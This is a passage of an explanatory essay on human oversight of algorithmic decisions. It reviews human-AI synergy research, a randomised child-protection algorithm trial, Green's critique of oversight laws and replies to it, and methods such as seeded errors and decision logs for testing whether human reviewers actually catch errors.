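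Some experiments find that a person and an AI working together outperform either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. Working with GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points, to a level above GPT-4o's own. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, and people may have less to add to a system that makes fewer errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), an analysis of seven clinical datasets, describes a "dominance trap" in settings where the AI already performs very well. It finds that synergy requires the person and the system to correct each other, which is possible only if they tend to make different mistakes.

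*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence from real decisions. In a US county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of the reports. In a randomised trial with 4,681 participants, the teams could consult an algorithm for some families but not others. The algorithm gave a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

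Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with the algorithm, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to information that complemented the score, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

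Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. Their comparison of workers with and without the algorithm is firmer because it comes directly from the randomised trial.

Unlike a loan officer who confirms credit scores and sees only the data that went into them, these social workers had facts that the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the new allegation, and they discussed each case as a group. The tool also gave them a risk score, not a decision to approve. Grimon and Mills think that the extra information and the group discussion may both have been crucial.

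### Green's case against oversight rules

The best-known critique of oversight rules, Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most research suggests they cannot do.

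Green gives examples of people trusting algorithms too much and of people wrongly overriding them. Police in London believed that a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode the recommendations of risk-assessment algorithms and typically made worse decisions when they did, for instance by detaining defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

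Green argues that oversight rules do harm if reviewers cannot do the job. One reason is that the rules make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can tell critics that a person has the final say. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it needs a better safeguard than an untested belief that judges can spot its errors.

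Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not decided to buy the software. The chief had already admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green does not want to remove the human and let the algorithm decide, but to make agencies prove their case before they use one:

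1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is acceptable for this decision at all. Some uses should be off limits, and others need too much individual judgement.
2. It tests how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It goes ahead only if the algorithm improves their decisions and they can perform the oversight expected of them.
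3. It publishes the evidence, and the public or an elected body must approve the plan.
4. After launch, it keeps monitoring how officials use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

### How far the critique holds

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that the solution lies in how institutions are designed, but notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on human biases. Laux proposes six principles from democratic theory that treat overseers as fallible: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's competence, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. In a benefits office, these might mean that reviewers serve fixed terms, two of them decide difficult cases together, and claimants can challenge a bad review in court.

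Another reply is that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need the power to change outcomes, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Some Polish advisers lacked that power, and Robodebt's targets gave staff the wrong intentions, so those cases don't show that well-supported reviewers would fail. But the radiologists in the mammogram study had good reason to get the diagnosis right, and wrong advice still misled them.

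Human review may also have value beyond accuracy. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness, including in the SCHUFA case. This is a good argument for letting people contest decisions, and Green is probably too pessimistic about such reviews. For example, a borrower who sends a receipt for a repaid debt gives the reviewer new information. People who contest a decision are also more likely than average to have suffered an error, so *e* is higher in these cases and the reviewer can more easily do some good. Green's other objection, that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, still stands.

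The demand for evidence can also count against human involvement. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI system's unreliability does not by itself justify human oversight, because people are unreliable too, and the question is whether involving them improves the outcome. A company whose reviewers failed a test might cite this argument to dismiss them and keep the system. Green would allow mostly automated decisions only where the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In other cases, Green would have people decide without the algorithm unless testing shows that it helps them.

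The child protection trial supports Green's proposal more than it refutes the critique. It shows that people can use an algorithm well, but it took a trial to find this out, because nobody could have known it from a policy saying that workers kept full discretion.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two extremes of compliance testing. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have received training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but an office could pass even if its reviewers caught no errors. At the other extreme, researchers observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This requires specialists in psychology or user research, and the results may not carry over to another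 workplace.

There are several options in between:

| Method | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether training, authority and tools exist | An auditor's time to read documents and interview staff |
| Rechecking overrides | Whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce | Finding out the right answer in each sampled case |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Preparing realistic cases, and reviewers' time |
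| Controlled experiment | Which screen, workload or training works best | Specialists, comparison groups and often several studies |
| Randomised field trial | Whether the people affected are better off | Thousands of cases and long-term data on outcomes |

Seeded errors, such as those in AESIA's forced-error mode, are the most practical way to measure *d*, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 27% to 73%. If they catch 100 of 200, it narrows to 43% to 57%.

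The test must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In the invented bank example, officers who catch half the errors must wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.5% of correct decisions. If they actually overturned 1%, the bank would need roughly 1,250 correct files to show with reasonable confidence that they met this limit. At three minutes a file, those files and 200 planted errors would take officers about 73 hours. A large bank could spare that time more easily than a small lender that has to repeat the test after each major update.

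Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. An officer who finds a mistake in every fifth file will probably look harder than one who finds a mistake once a day. Airport security deals with this by using software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags while screeners work. A bank could similarly add invented applicants, provided it removed them before they entered its accounts.

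No test can determine how good reviewers must be, because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no "ground truth" for what counts as safe enough. At a minimum, review intended to improve accuracy should not add errors. A regulator or the organisation still has to decide how much better than that the reviewers must be. If nobody sets the threshold beforehand, a company can later defend almost any arrangement as the best available.

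### Can logs prove that oversight took place?

Logs cost much less than experiments, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to keep them. But Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a bare log of events cannot even establish that a person was able to intervene. An entry might read "14:03, application 5127 refused, confirmed by officer 27". It does not show whether officer 27 had the authority to reverse the refusal at 14:03, or how long the officer had before it took effect. Protecting the log against tampering would not supply this information.

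Janssen therefore argues that records must show what each event means legally and how events relate to one another. For oversight, they must include the officer's authority and the time available to intervene. Even then, the record would show only that the officer could have intervened, and it might be incomplete or false. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with increasingly detailed records, but has not yet reported results.

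A log can disprove careful oversight more easily than it can prove it. An officer who confirmed 300 refusals in 20 minutes spent an average of four seconds on each and did not review them carefully. An average of four minutes proves much less, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

A bank can design its log to collect better evidence. If officers record a provisional decision before they see the score, the bank can measure how often they disagreed with the system and how often they then changed their minds. If the bank also plants errors, it can count how many each officer caught.
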